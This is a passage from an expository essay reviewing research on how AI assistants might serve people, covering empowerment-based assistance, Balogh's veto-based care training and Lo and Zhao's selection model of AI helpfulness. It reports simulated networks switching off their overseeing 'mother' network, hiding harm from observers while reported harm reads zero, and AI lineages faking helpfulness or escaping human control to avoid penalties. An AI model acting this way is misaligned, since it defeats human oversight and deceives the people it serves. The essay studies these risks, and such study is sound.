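A robot that doesn't know which room someone wants to enter can still open doors. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, propose training assistants to increase a person's empowerment, a measure of how many different outcomes the person can reliably bring about. They define it as

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(A)} I(A; S_T \mid s).$$

Here $s$ is the present situation, $A$ is a sequence of actions and $S_T$ is the situation $T$ steps later. The mutual information, $I$, is how much we learn about $S_T$ from knowing $A$. The formula uses whichever mix of actions, $p(A)$, makes $I$ as large as possible.

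If the person can reach each outcome with certainty, empowerment in bits is the logarithm to base 2 of the number of distinguishable outcomes. A woman who can reach two rooms has $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. If a robot enables her to reach eight, she has $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits, so the robot has added 2 bits. But if a broken lift takes her to one of eight floors at random, whichever button she presses, the buttons give her no bits.

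In an example from Du and colleagues, a robot controls four doors, but only two are worth opening. Of the other two, one is too small for the person and one leads to a place they can already reach.

They tested the idea in a simulated grid where blocks surrounded a person. The robot could move the blocks but didn't know where the person wanted to go. When the person was in the centre, a robot that inferred the goal succeeded every time if it considered two possible goals and one was correct. Its success rate was 55% when neither was correct and 50% when it considered every square a possible goal. It failed when it put a block on the goal by mistake, because the person then waited beside the block, which gave the robot no new information about the goal.

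A robot that increased empowerment succeeded in all 100 trials, but the person took 4.8 steps on average, compared with about 2.6 when the robot was given two possible goals, one of which was right. In a separate test with real people, a rougher version of the method helped them land a simulated spacecraft by making it easier to control.

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) compare this kind of help to good parenting, in which a parent enables a child to make choices that matter instead of deciding how the child's life should turn out. They measure "effective empowerment", which is how much a person's actual behaviour affects what happens later. The original measure was how much the person could affect what happens later if they used their options as fully as possible. The change made the method practical in more complicated settings.

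They tried it in the cooking game *Overcooked*, using a program that imitated human players in place of a real person. In a cramped kitchen, the new assistant helped the player score 91. The score was 69 with an assistant that acted at random, 39 with one that inferred the player's reward, and 5 with the method from 2020. In another kitchen, the new assistant waited for the player to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one to the same pot, although a different pot was nearly full. This could help a player who had a reason to start a new pot, but someone who had forgotten about the nearly full one might prefer a reminder.

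Myers and colleagues also prove that increasing effective empowerment raises a lower limit on the person's average reward if the person can eventually reach any situation, the assistant looks far enough ahead, and the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all situations. Real goals are not spread evenly. A patient would value one effective medicine more than a thousand ways of arranging the furniture, but counting outcomes gives each arrangement as much weight as a recovery.

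The paper's own example of the danger is a couple who decide to have a child. They will have far fewer choices of holiday, so an assistant that maximised their options might try to stop them. By contrast, an assistant that looked far enough ahead would keep a stair gate shut for a toddler without knowing anything about what toddlers want. Opening the gate would give the child more places to go in the next minute, but a bad fall would leave it with far fewer for months.

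A high empowerment score can also hide dependence on the assistant. Myers and colleagues measure a person's influence while the assistant is helping, so someone who could do a great deal with it and almost nothing without it would still score well. To avoid the fate of the people in Forster's story, developers would also have to measure what people can do when the assistant is switched off.

### When helping one person costs another

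Most carers have more than one person to think about. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied what happens to a bystander when an assistant serves only its user. They put all three in five-by-five grids with walls and movable boxes, using 400 generated layouts. They trained some assistants to widen the user's options and others to infer the user's goal, then compared the bystander's empowerment with these assistants to its level with one that acted at random.

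The table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment, out of 100 layouts in each row.

| What the assistant could do | Assistant widens the user's options | Assistant infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

None of these assistants had the goal of harming the bystander. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another left a bystander trapped in a corner because its user never needed to go there. A third froze the bystander whenever it tried to move while the user was nearby. Yang and colleagues suggest that assistants that inferred the user's goal froze the bystander because they treated its movements as interference.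 The assistants that widened options already expected the bystander to move at random, which may have given them less reason to freeze anyone.

Assistants that widened the user's options harmed the bystander less often when they could move any box than when they could move only those nearby, perhaps because the extra power gave them more ways to help the user without getting in anybody's way. The percentages show how often bystanders lost influence, but a small loss counts the same as a large one. The simulated bystanders also never learned to avoid the assistant, though real people might.

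One remedy is to have the assistant increase both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 layouts, giving both people equal weight. In 106 of them, an assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. The new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user got less reward. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that there is no correct answer about whom to favour. Parents with several children have the same problem. Companies that sell assistants may be under pressure to make them favour their owners.

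### Teaching a machine to put care first

An assistant can infer someone's wants or widen their options only if its developers have already made it want to do so. Csaba Balogh (2026) asks how a machine could learn to give other people priority and keep doing so as it learns more. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, a preprint from November, argues that a machine has to be a child before it can be the mother in Hinton's proposal.

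In Balogh's simulated world, a "mother" network raises a "child" network, and the people who need care are third parties, Anna and Béla. Sometimes one of them asks for water and must get it within two steps. The child network prefers to work on its own task, which Balogh compares to a video game. It can give water, work on its task, do a faster version of the task that leaves no time to help, or replace the water, which may be poisoned.

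A fixed vocabulary of harm grades what happens to the other person: 1 if they get clean water or come to no harm, 0.2 if nobody serves them in time, and 0 if they are poisoned. A learned measure of acceptability uses these grades to score each possible action, taking into account what the network could still do afterwards. A veto blocks every action that scores below 0.5, and the network takes its preferred action from those that remain. If every action scores below 0.5, it must take one with the highest score.

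Suppose Anna is waiting, the water is poisoned and two steps remain. Giving her the water scores 0 and the fast task scores 0.2. The ordinary task also scores 0.2, because it harms nobody immediately but leaves too little time to replace the water and then serve it. Replacing the water now scores 1, and the veto leaves this as the only choice. In an earlier test, where Balogh trained the measure on immediate effects alone, one of five networks kept choosing the ordinary task in this situation and failed to help people it could have helped.

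During the upbringing, the mother network checks what the child network proposes. If the proposal is harmful, the mother ends the child's turn without reward and takes the right action itself, and the child's measure learns to reproduce the mother's judgements. When the mother only corrected the mistake and the child kept its reward, the child did not learn to help, because the mother did the work for it.

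Balogh also proves that a network trained only on its own reward cannot learn care if nothing in that reward depends on the other person. The proof uses a second world that is identical except that every label is reversed, so poisoning counts as good and relief as harm. The network's reward and the effects of its actions are unchanged, so it learns the same behaviour in both worlds, and that behaviour can't be a response to what is good for Anna. Balogh ran this comparison and the results were identical.

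Anna's thanks could count as reward for the network, but it would then help her only while her thanks brought more reward than its task. The proof also doesn't rule out a language model learning to care about people, since its training may contain many signals that depend on how they fare.

Giving care a large weight is not enough either. Suppose helping is worth 3 to the network, its own task is worth 10, and the design multiplies the value of any harmful choice by 0.1. Ignoring Anna is then worth 1, so the network helps. If the task becomes worth 40, ignoring her is worth 4, and the network carries on with the task. A smaller multiplier only raises the reward needed to make the network choose harm. In Balogh's world, that takes a single extra reward of about 36 with a multiplier of 0.5, about 3,400 with 0.01, and about 34 million with one millionth. Subtracting a fixed penalty has the same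 weakness unless there is a known limit on how valuable the task can become. A veto avoids this weakness because the network can't choose a blocked action, however much that action is worth.

The main experiment tested whether care would survive further learning. Balogh added a second world, in which the network drafts a reply privately before saying it to someone, and one word is harmful if said aloud. Once the networks had learned which actions to permit in both worlds, Balogh trained them on another task designed to make their internal representations of harmful and harmless speech similar. A protective rule shrank or rejected any update that would have stopped the network from making all its earlier judgements by a set margin.

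The protected networks completed all 270 speech episodes without a harmful word and caused no avoidable harm in any of the 486 total episodes. In 54 of the water episodes, the water was poisoned and only one step remained at the start, so some harm was unavoidable. The networks failed to serve the person in time, which was better than poisoning the person. Without protection, two of three networks came to forbid every action in some situations, and the third permitted harmful speech.

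The 486 episodes are a smaller test than they sound, because they come from three networks, each tested on the same 162 starting positions, and no episode lasts more than two actions. An ordinary program that calculated the consequences exactly made the same choices every time. The useful result is that a network could learn these judgements and keep them while its internal workings changed. Care also reduced the reward a network earned from its own task, and a network without the veto earned about three times as much.

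Another test shows why the measure should depend on what happens to people rather than on reports of it. Balogh gave the networks a way to hide harm from the observer. A network that had learned from reports hid harm on almost every step, and caused 22 times the unavoidable amount while the reported harm was zero. One that had learned from people's actual condition caused only the unavoidable harm. But this design would also fail if a network could fake the person's relief itself, much as a dummy quietens a hungry baby without feeding it.

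All of this happened in a small world whose rules Balogh had fully specified. When two people made requests at once, or water was limited, the original measure permitted some harmful actions because it didn't make the necessary distinctions. The guarantees also hold only if the veto and the update rule stay protected, and they protect a mistaken judgement just as much as a correct one. Balogh increased the network's incentive to ignore people but not its intelligence, and Hinton's worry is about more intelligent systems.

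Balogh also doesn't show that the network would choose to keep caring, as Hinton expects a caring AI to do. The child network often switched the mother off when it could do so during its upbringing and the reward for its own task was twice the thanks for helping. The veto gives other people priority, but the network's goal is still to get on with its task, whereas the mother in Hinton's analogy would get out of bed because she wanted her baby to be well.

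### What each design has to know about a person

| Design | What the machine must know | What it can do without | A typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring wants | Everything the person might want, how likely each is, and how reliable their words and actions are | Which of these they want at the start | Leaving out the real want, or trusting a bad answer |
| Widening options | What the person can do, and which outcomes count as different | What they want | Treating trivial and vital options alike |
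| Instilling care | What harms the person, what help they need and how soon, and what each action leads to | Their identity and their other goals | Missing a kind of harm that nobody listed |

The designs therefore suit different people. An adult can answer questions and correct mistakes, so a machine has a good chance of inferring what she wants. Someone who can act but won't say what he is planning may do better with more options and fewer questions. A newborn baby can't answer questions or make use of more options. Its carer has to know in advance that hunger and cold are bad for it, which is the kind of knowledge Balogh's vocabulary supplies.

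A machine could combine the designs, but Du and colleagues point out that once their goal-inferring robot had put a block on the goal, switching to empowerment would have made it move the block away. A household robot might ask what someone wants when the answer is likely to be reliable, keep the person's options open when it isn't, and always refuse anything on a list of harms.

The vaccination would still be a problem for the robot, because the girl says no, holding her still reduces her options for a minute, and the needle hurts. To have her vaccinated anyway, as her father does, the robot would need to know that measles is worse than a sore arm, and its developers would need to have decided when it may overrule her.

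## Whether the stronger party keeps serving once it no longer needs the weaker

A household robot that depends on its owners for electricity and repairs benefits from taking good care of them. If it could get both without them, it would need another reason to keep helping. People once depended on horses in a similar way, and fed and sheltered them in return for work until engines could do the work instead.

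### What became of working horses

American farms had almost 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and fewer than 3.4 million in 1958, according to *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959). The number fell by 44% from 1920 to 1940, 46% from 1940 to 1950 and 57% from 1950 to 1958. Over roughly the same period, the number of tractors rose from about 246,000 to nearly 4.7 million (Southeast AgNet, 2026). Tractors worked faster, and a 1943 study in the South found that for some jobs they cut operating expenses per acre by up to half.

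Some of the animals became pet food. In 1940 the number that inspected plants slaughtered for animal food equalled 6% of that year's fall in the total. By 1956 it equalled about 49%, and most of the meat went to dogs and cats. (Farms were still breeding some foals, so the share of all departing horses that went to these plants was smaller.)

But most of the fall in horse numbers didn't require slaughter. Few horses live past 30, so nearly all those alive in 1920 would have been dead by 1958 anyway. Farmers mainly stopped replacing them. The fall is weak evidence that people treated individual horses badly, just as the huge number of chickens is no evidence that people treat them well. Unlike horses, people decide for themselves whether to have children, so a machine that lost interest in them could not reduce their numbers just by not breeding them. It could still stop supplying things they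 depended on, or take land and energy they needed.

People kept a few horses they didn't need for work. In 1956, about 15% of the horses and mules left on farms did no farm work or only carried riders. Kentucky Equine Research's *Changes in the Horse Industry* says that the number of horses, mules and donkeys bottomed out in the 1970s and then slowly recovered, presumably because many people enjoy riding. People's enjoyment of horses kept them from disappearing, but it supported far fewer of them than work had.

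### Why care sometimes outlasts use

A shepherd may keep a sheepdog for years after it becomes too stiff to work. A daughter may go on visiting her father after dementia has left him unable to recognise or repay her. In both cases the carer became attached while still gaining something from the relationship, and stayed attached after the gain ended.

Attachment is rarely the only reason the stronger party keeps serving, though. The daughter may feel that she owes her father for bringing her up, her relatives would think badly of her if she abandoned him, and a pension may pay for much of his care. The shepherd is under less outside pressure to keep a retired dog, but the dog is cheap to feed. Six idle horses cost a farmer much more to keep, however fond of them he was.

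A very capable AI might need only a small share of its resources to support people, as the shepherd does to keep his dog. That would help people only if the AI had become attached to them, and the example of the horses shows that years of working together don't guarantee attachment.

### How partnerships between species break down

A mutualism is a partnership in which two species benefit each other. In a 2004 review, the biologist Joel Sachs and colleagues distinguished two ways that helping a partner can benefit the helper in return. The partners may stay together for so long that each does well only if the other does, or each may be able to choose helpful partners and abandon the rest. If neither is true, an individual that takes help but gives none will usually do better than one that gives it. The partnership can also weaken if one side stops needing what the other provides.

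In yeast, a partnership can break down quickly once the partners no longer need each other. In *Resource Availability Modulates the Cooperative and Competitive Nature of a Microbial Cross-Feeding* (2016), Hoek, Axelrod and colleagues grew two strains that each supplied an amino acid the other needed. Depending on how much of these amino acids was freely available, the relationship ranged from neither strain being able to live without the other to one strain eliminating the other. The outcome depended on whether the strains could get the amino acids elsewhere, and they didn't have to evolve first.

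Partners can also evolve away from each other. *Concurrent ecological and evolutionary processes contribute to mutualism breakdown*, a study of legumes and the bacteria that live with them, lists three ways a partner can do this: becoming a parasite, switching to another host or starting to live alone. An AI that relied on people could similarly keep using their electricity while doing less for them, turn to other machines for repairs, or run its own power supply. *Mutualism breakdown underpins evolutionary rescue in an obligate cross-feeding bacterial consortium* suggests that independence may be the best response to stress when the partnership prevents both sides from adapting. An AI could therefore gain most from managing without people during a crisis, although that might also be when it most needed their help.

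### A model in which helping people pays

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), the economist Andrew Lo and his colleague Chaoyi Zhao use a five-step model to work out when a crisis would favour AI systems that help people.

1. AI systems belong to lineages, such as all the copies of one model family. In each cycle of training and deployment, the copies earn resources that pay for more copies.
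2. In an ordinary cycle, a copy that spends everything on its own growth leaves $m$ copies. One that provides a service to people gives up a share $c$ of its resources and leaves $m(1-c)$.
3. With probability $p$, a cycle brings a failure that hits all copies at once, such as a fault in shared hardware or a loss of power.
4. After a failure, a copy has successors only if someone restores it. The lineage's own repairs provide $h_A$ successors per copy, and human repairs provide a further $h_H$ for each copy that people choose to restore.
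5. People restore a copy that helped them with probability $s$, and one that didn't with probability $1-s$.

Lo and Zhao call a copy aligned when it helps people, whatever its motives. A lineage's aligned share, $f$, is the fraction of its copies that help in a given cycle.

Suppose a copy leaves 2 successors in an ordinary cycle, or 1.8 if it helps people. One cycle in twenty brings a failure, after which people restore all the helpful copies and no others, and each restored copy leaves 1 successor. A lineage that never helps dies out at the first failure. A lineage that always helps grows by a factor of 1.8 in an ordinary cycle and stays the same size after a failure. A lineage in which half the copies help grows by a factor of 1.9 in an ordinary cycle and halves after a failure. If the half-helpful and fully helpful lineages start at the same size, the half-helpful one will be about five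 times as large after 100 cycles that include five failures.

Helping is a kind of insurance here. The lineage pays for it in ordinary cycles and benefits after failures, so it does best with some insurance but not too much. If people's only response is to restore copies after failures, and they favour the helpful ones at least slightly, the aligned share that selection favours is

$$f^* = \frac{p}{c} - (1-p)\frac{1-s}{r} - (1-p)\frac{h_A/h_H}{r}, \qquad r = 2s-1,$$

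with any result below 0 counting as 0 and any result above 1 as 1. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second subtracts the protection that unhelpful copies get because people restore them by mistake, and the third subtracts what the lineage can repair for itself. In the example, $f^*$ is 50%. It falls to about 45% if people judge correctly 95% of the time, and to 18% if they do so 80% of the time.

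Selection preserves helpfulness only if helping people benefits the helpful lineage more than its rivals. Suppose one lineage provides health services, and the healthier population builds more data centres for every lineage. The helpful lineage used its own resources to provide the services, but its rivals gained just as much. If people restore helpful and unhelpful copies equally often, selection favours lineages that don't help, for the same reason that cooperators disappear in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

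People can also reward helpful copies in ordinary cycles, with money or computing power for example. Let $B$ be the size of this reward as a share of a copy's ordinary output. Selection then favours a fully helpful lineage when

$$rB \ge c.$$

Lo and Zhao point out that this resembles Hamilton's rule, with the accuracy of people's judgement, $r$, in place of relatedness. Accurate judgement makes rewards more likely to reach the lineages that help, just as relatedness makes help more likely to reach other carriers of the gene for helping. If helping uses up 10% of a copy's resources and people judge perfectly, a reward worth 10% of its output is enough to offset the loss. If people are right 80% of the time, $r$ is 0.6 and the reward has to be about 17%.

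### How the incentive can disappear

Without ordinary rewards, the incentive to help has two limits. People's accuracy has to be above

$$s_{\min} = \frac{(1-p)\,c\,(1+h_A/h_H)+p}{(1-p)\,c+2p},$$

and the lineage's own repair capacity, as a fraction of people's, has to be below

$$h_{\max} = \frac{rp}{(1-p)\,c} - (1-s).$$

In the example, a lineage that can't repair itself will help people only if people judge correctly more than 74% of the time. If people always judge correctly, the lineage stops helping once it can do about 53% as much repair as they can. These limits become 86% and 20% if failures happen once in fifty cycles instead of once in twenty. More reliable AI systems would therefore have less incentive to help people, because the systems would need rescuing less often.

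A lineage might also spend resources to become more independent. Suppose people judge correctly 95% of the time and $h_H$ is 1. Each unit of resources the lineage spends on helping people brings it 9 extra units of human repair after a failure. If a unit spent on its own repair technology brings only 8 extra units of repair, selection favours helping people and not investing in the technology. If it brings 10, selection switches abruptly to favour investing and not helping.

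AI systems' dependence on people can weaken even if the technology stays the same. If people can carry out only a limited number of repairs, each AI copy gets a smaller share of them as the AI population grows. People may also stop judging AI systems accurately, because checking what the systems really do takes effort. If everyone benefits equally from the checking, those who leave it to others get the benefit without the effort, and in the model they eventually replace those who check.

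People could instead restrict the copying of any system they judge unhelpful. But if their judgement is imperfect, severe penalties can favour fakes over helpful systems. Suppose that helping reduces a system's growth by 10%, faking helpfulness reduces it by 15%, escaping human control reduces it by 20%, and people misjudge one system in ten. Genuine help then does best if the penalty reduces growth by between about 12% and 56%. Below that range, open selfishness does best. Above it, faking does best, because people sometimes penalise helpful systems by mistake but never penalise successful fakes.

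### When some help is still too little

Even if selection favours some help, people may not get enough of it to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful activity raises human population growth, that all other AI activity lowers it, and that both effects get stronger as AI becomes more common relative to people. The share of helpful activity that people need in the long run is

$$f_{\text{req}} = \frac{\beta_- - \gamma_H/\Lambda_\infty}{\beta_+ + \beta_-}.$$

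Here $\beta_+$ is the benefit of helpful AI activity, $\beta_-$ is the harm from all other AI activity, $\gamma_H$ is how fast the human population would grow without AI, and $\Lambda_\infty$ is the limit of AI's influence. If the benefit and the harm are equal and the influence has no limit, people need half of all AI activity to be helpful.

Suppose people judge correctly 95% of the time and the lineage can do a tenth as much repair as people can. With the other numbers from the example, selection favours an aligned share of about 34%. About a third of what AI does would benefit people, but the human population would still shrink towards zero if AI can grow faster than people without their help.

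The result is different if AI systems cannot repair themselves at all. As the human population declines, each failure destroys more of the AI population, so AI does less harm and people can recover. This dependence protects people even from an AI that helps them too little, because it can't get rid of them without endangering itself.

Chance can also affect the outcome. In one set of 1,000 simulations, human repair capacity grew with the human population, and the runs differed only in when failures happened. In 52% of the runs, the aligned share reached a level safe for people within ten human generations. Early failures tended to help people because they slowed the AI population down while human repair capacity was still growing.

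Lo and Zhao also tried 400,000 random combinations of settings without ordinary rewards or self-repair. Only 2.4% of them produced a large enough aligned share. This rose to 99.7% when they assumed more frequent failures, less burdensome help, better judgement and a lower required share all at once. They warn that these figures are not probabilities of what will happen, because nobody knows the real values of the settings.

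### Which assumptions matter, and what people could measure

The outcome depends heavily on whether copies of the same lineage act independently, so that some help while others don't. If they all act alike in each cycle, the lineage can't protect itself by having only some copies help, and selection favours either always helping or never helping. In the example with perfect judgement, full helpfulness would then survive only until the lineage could do about 16% as much repair as people, whereas with independent copies some help would survive until 53%. Copies of one model may well act alike because they share weights, although they face different users and tasks.

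The forecast of human decline depends on a different assumption, that AI activity harms people if it doesn't help them. Lo and Zhao don't derive this from an account of how people and AI would compete for food, land or energy. An AI that worked on its own projects where people never go might do them little harm.

Selection in the model is also slow. In three cases that Lo and Zhao simulated, with 50 AI cycles per human generation, the aligned share typically took between 12 and 45 human generations to come close to its final value. At 25 years per generation, even 12 generations would take 300 years. Developers will redesign AI many times before then, and their choices could easily matter more than such selection for the next few decades.

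Researchers could start measuring some of these quantities now. To measure self-repair, they could give AI agents a broken copy of the agents' own software in a sealed environment and see how often they get it running without human help. To estimate how accurately people reward helpfulness, researchers could compare which systems customers return to after an outage with independent ratings of how much good those systems did. The two might match poorly, since people often prefer a chatbot that flatters them. The frequency of failures is harder to measure because Lo and Zhao have no record of failures severe enough to fit their definition.

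### Help that needs a return and care that does not

Lo and Zhao's helpful lineages seem to help people only as long as people provide repairs in return. Gopnik would call this a contract, and the baby in Hinton's analogy could never keep its side of one. A system that cared about people would keep helping them after they could no longer repair anything.

But an AI's care might not last in a population of competing systems. Suppose a caring lineage multiplies 5% less than a selfish rival in each ordinary cycle because it helps people, and people do nothing to favour it. After 50 cycles, its size relative to the rival will have fallen to about 8% of what it was at the start. The caring systems become a small minority even if none of them stops caring.

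Human parents care for a newborn without needing anything from it, but natural selection would probably have weakened that care if it hadn't helped offspring survive. AI systems' care for people would have no similar pressure maintaining it unless people, laws or other AI systems supplied one.

This argument is much weaker when there is little competition. A woman who spends her savings on an old dog is poorer than a neighbour who has no pets, but the neighbour doesn't replace her. If developers decide which systems to copy, or if caring AIs can stop selfish ones from spreading, as Hinton hopes, then a caring lineage doesn't have to outgrow its rivals. Whether AIs kept caring would then depend on who controlled the copying, and the incentives in Lo and Zhao's model would matter mainly if nobody controlled it.

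### Whether people and AI could become one unit

People would be safer from abandonment if AI could never do without them. Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, ask whether growing mutual dependence could eventually join humans and AI into a single unit that selection acts on as a whole. They compare this with the origin of complex cells, in which two separate microbes became one organism. One of them became the mitochondria, which supply most of the cell's usable energy. A mitochondrion can't leave and breed on its own, so it generally does well only if the cell does.

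Two things can depend on each other without forming one unit. *When does a tool become part of an individual?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, explains that for humans and AI to form one, their combinations would have to vary, reproduce and pass on their organisation. A woman and the AI assistant she relies on all day don't meet this condition, because her children are born without it and its developers can copy it without her. A family would come closer if the same AI helped to bring up each generation, and if families with better AIs had more children who kept using those AIs.

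Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) consider the opposite possibility, that AI could evolve by itself. They suggest, according to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, that a language model might predict which abilities it needs to survive, then find the code for them and add it to itself. Bacteria do something similar when they acquire genes for antibiotic resistance from other lineages, but they can't plan what to look for. Like Boudry and Friederich, Müller and his co-authors think catastrophe is less likely if people control AI reproduction as breeders do. A system that could acquire the abilities it lacked would be hard to keep dependent on people, and so a poor candidate for a permanent union with them.

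Even a successful union with AI might not give people what they want. A press release from idw, a German science news service, quotes the view that many of life's great transitions "involved a loss of autonomy" but led to more complex and stable forms. Mitochondria, for example, have lost most of their ancestors' genes, and the cell around them largely controls their growth. People in a similar union with AI might be safe from abandonment but have no say in its direction. The press release also says that the outcome for humans and AI will depend more on governments and other institutions than on the technology.
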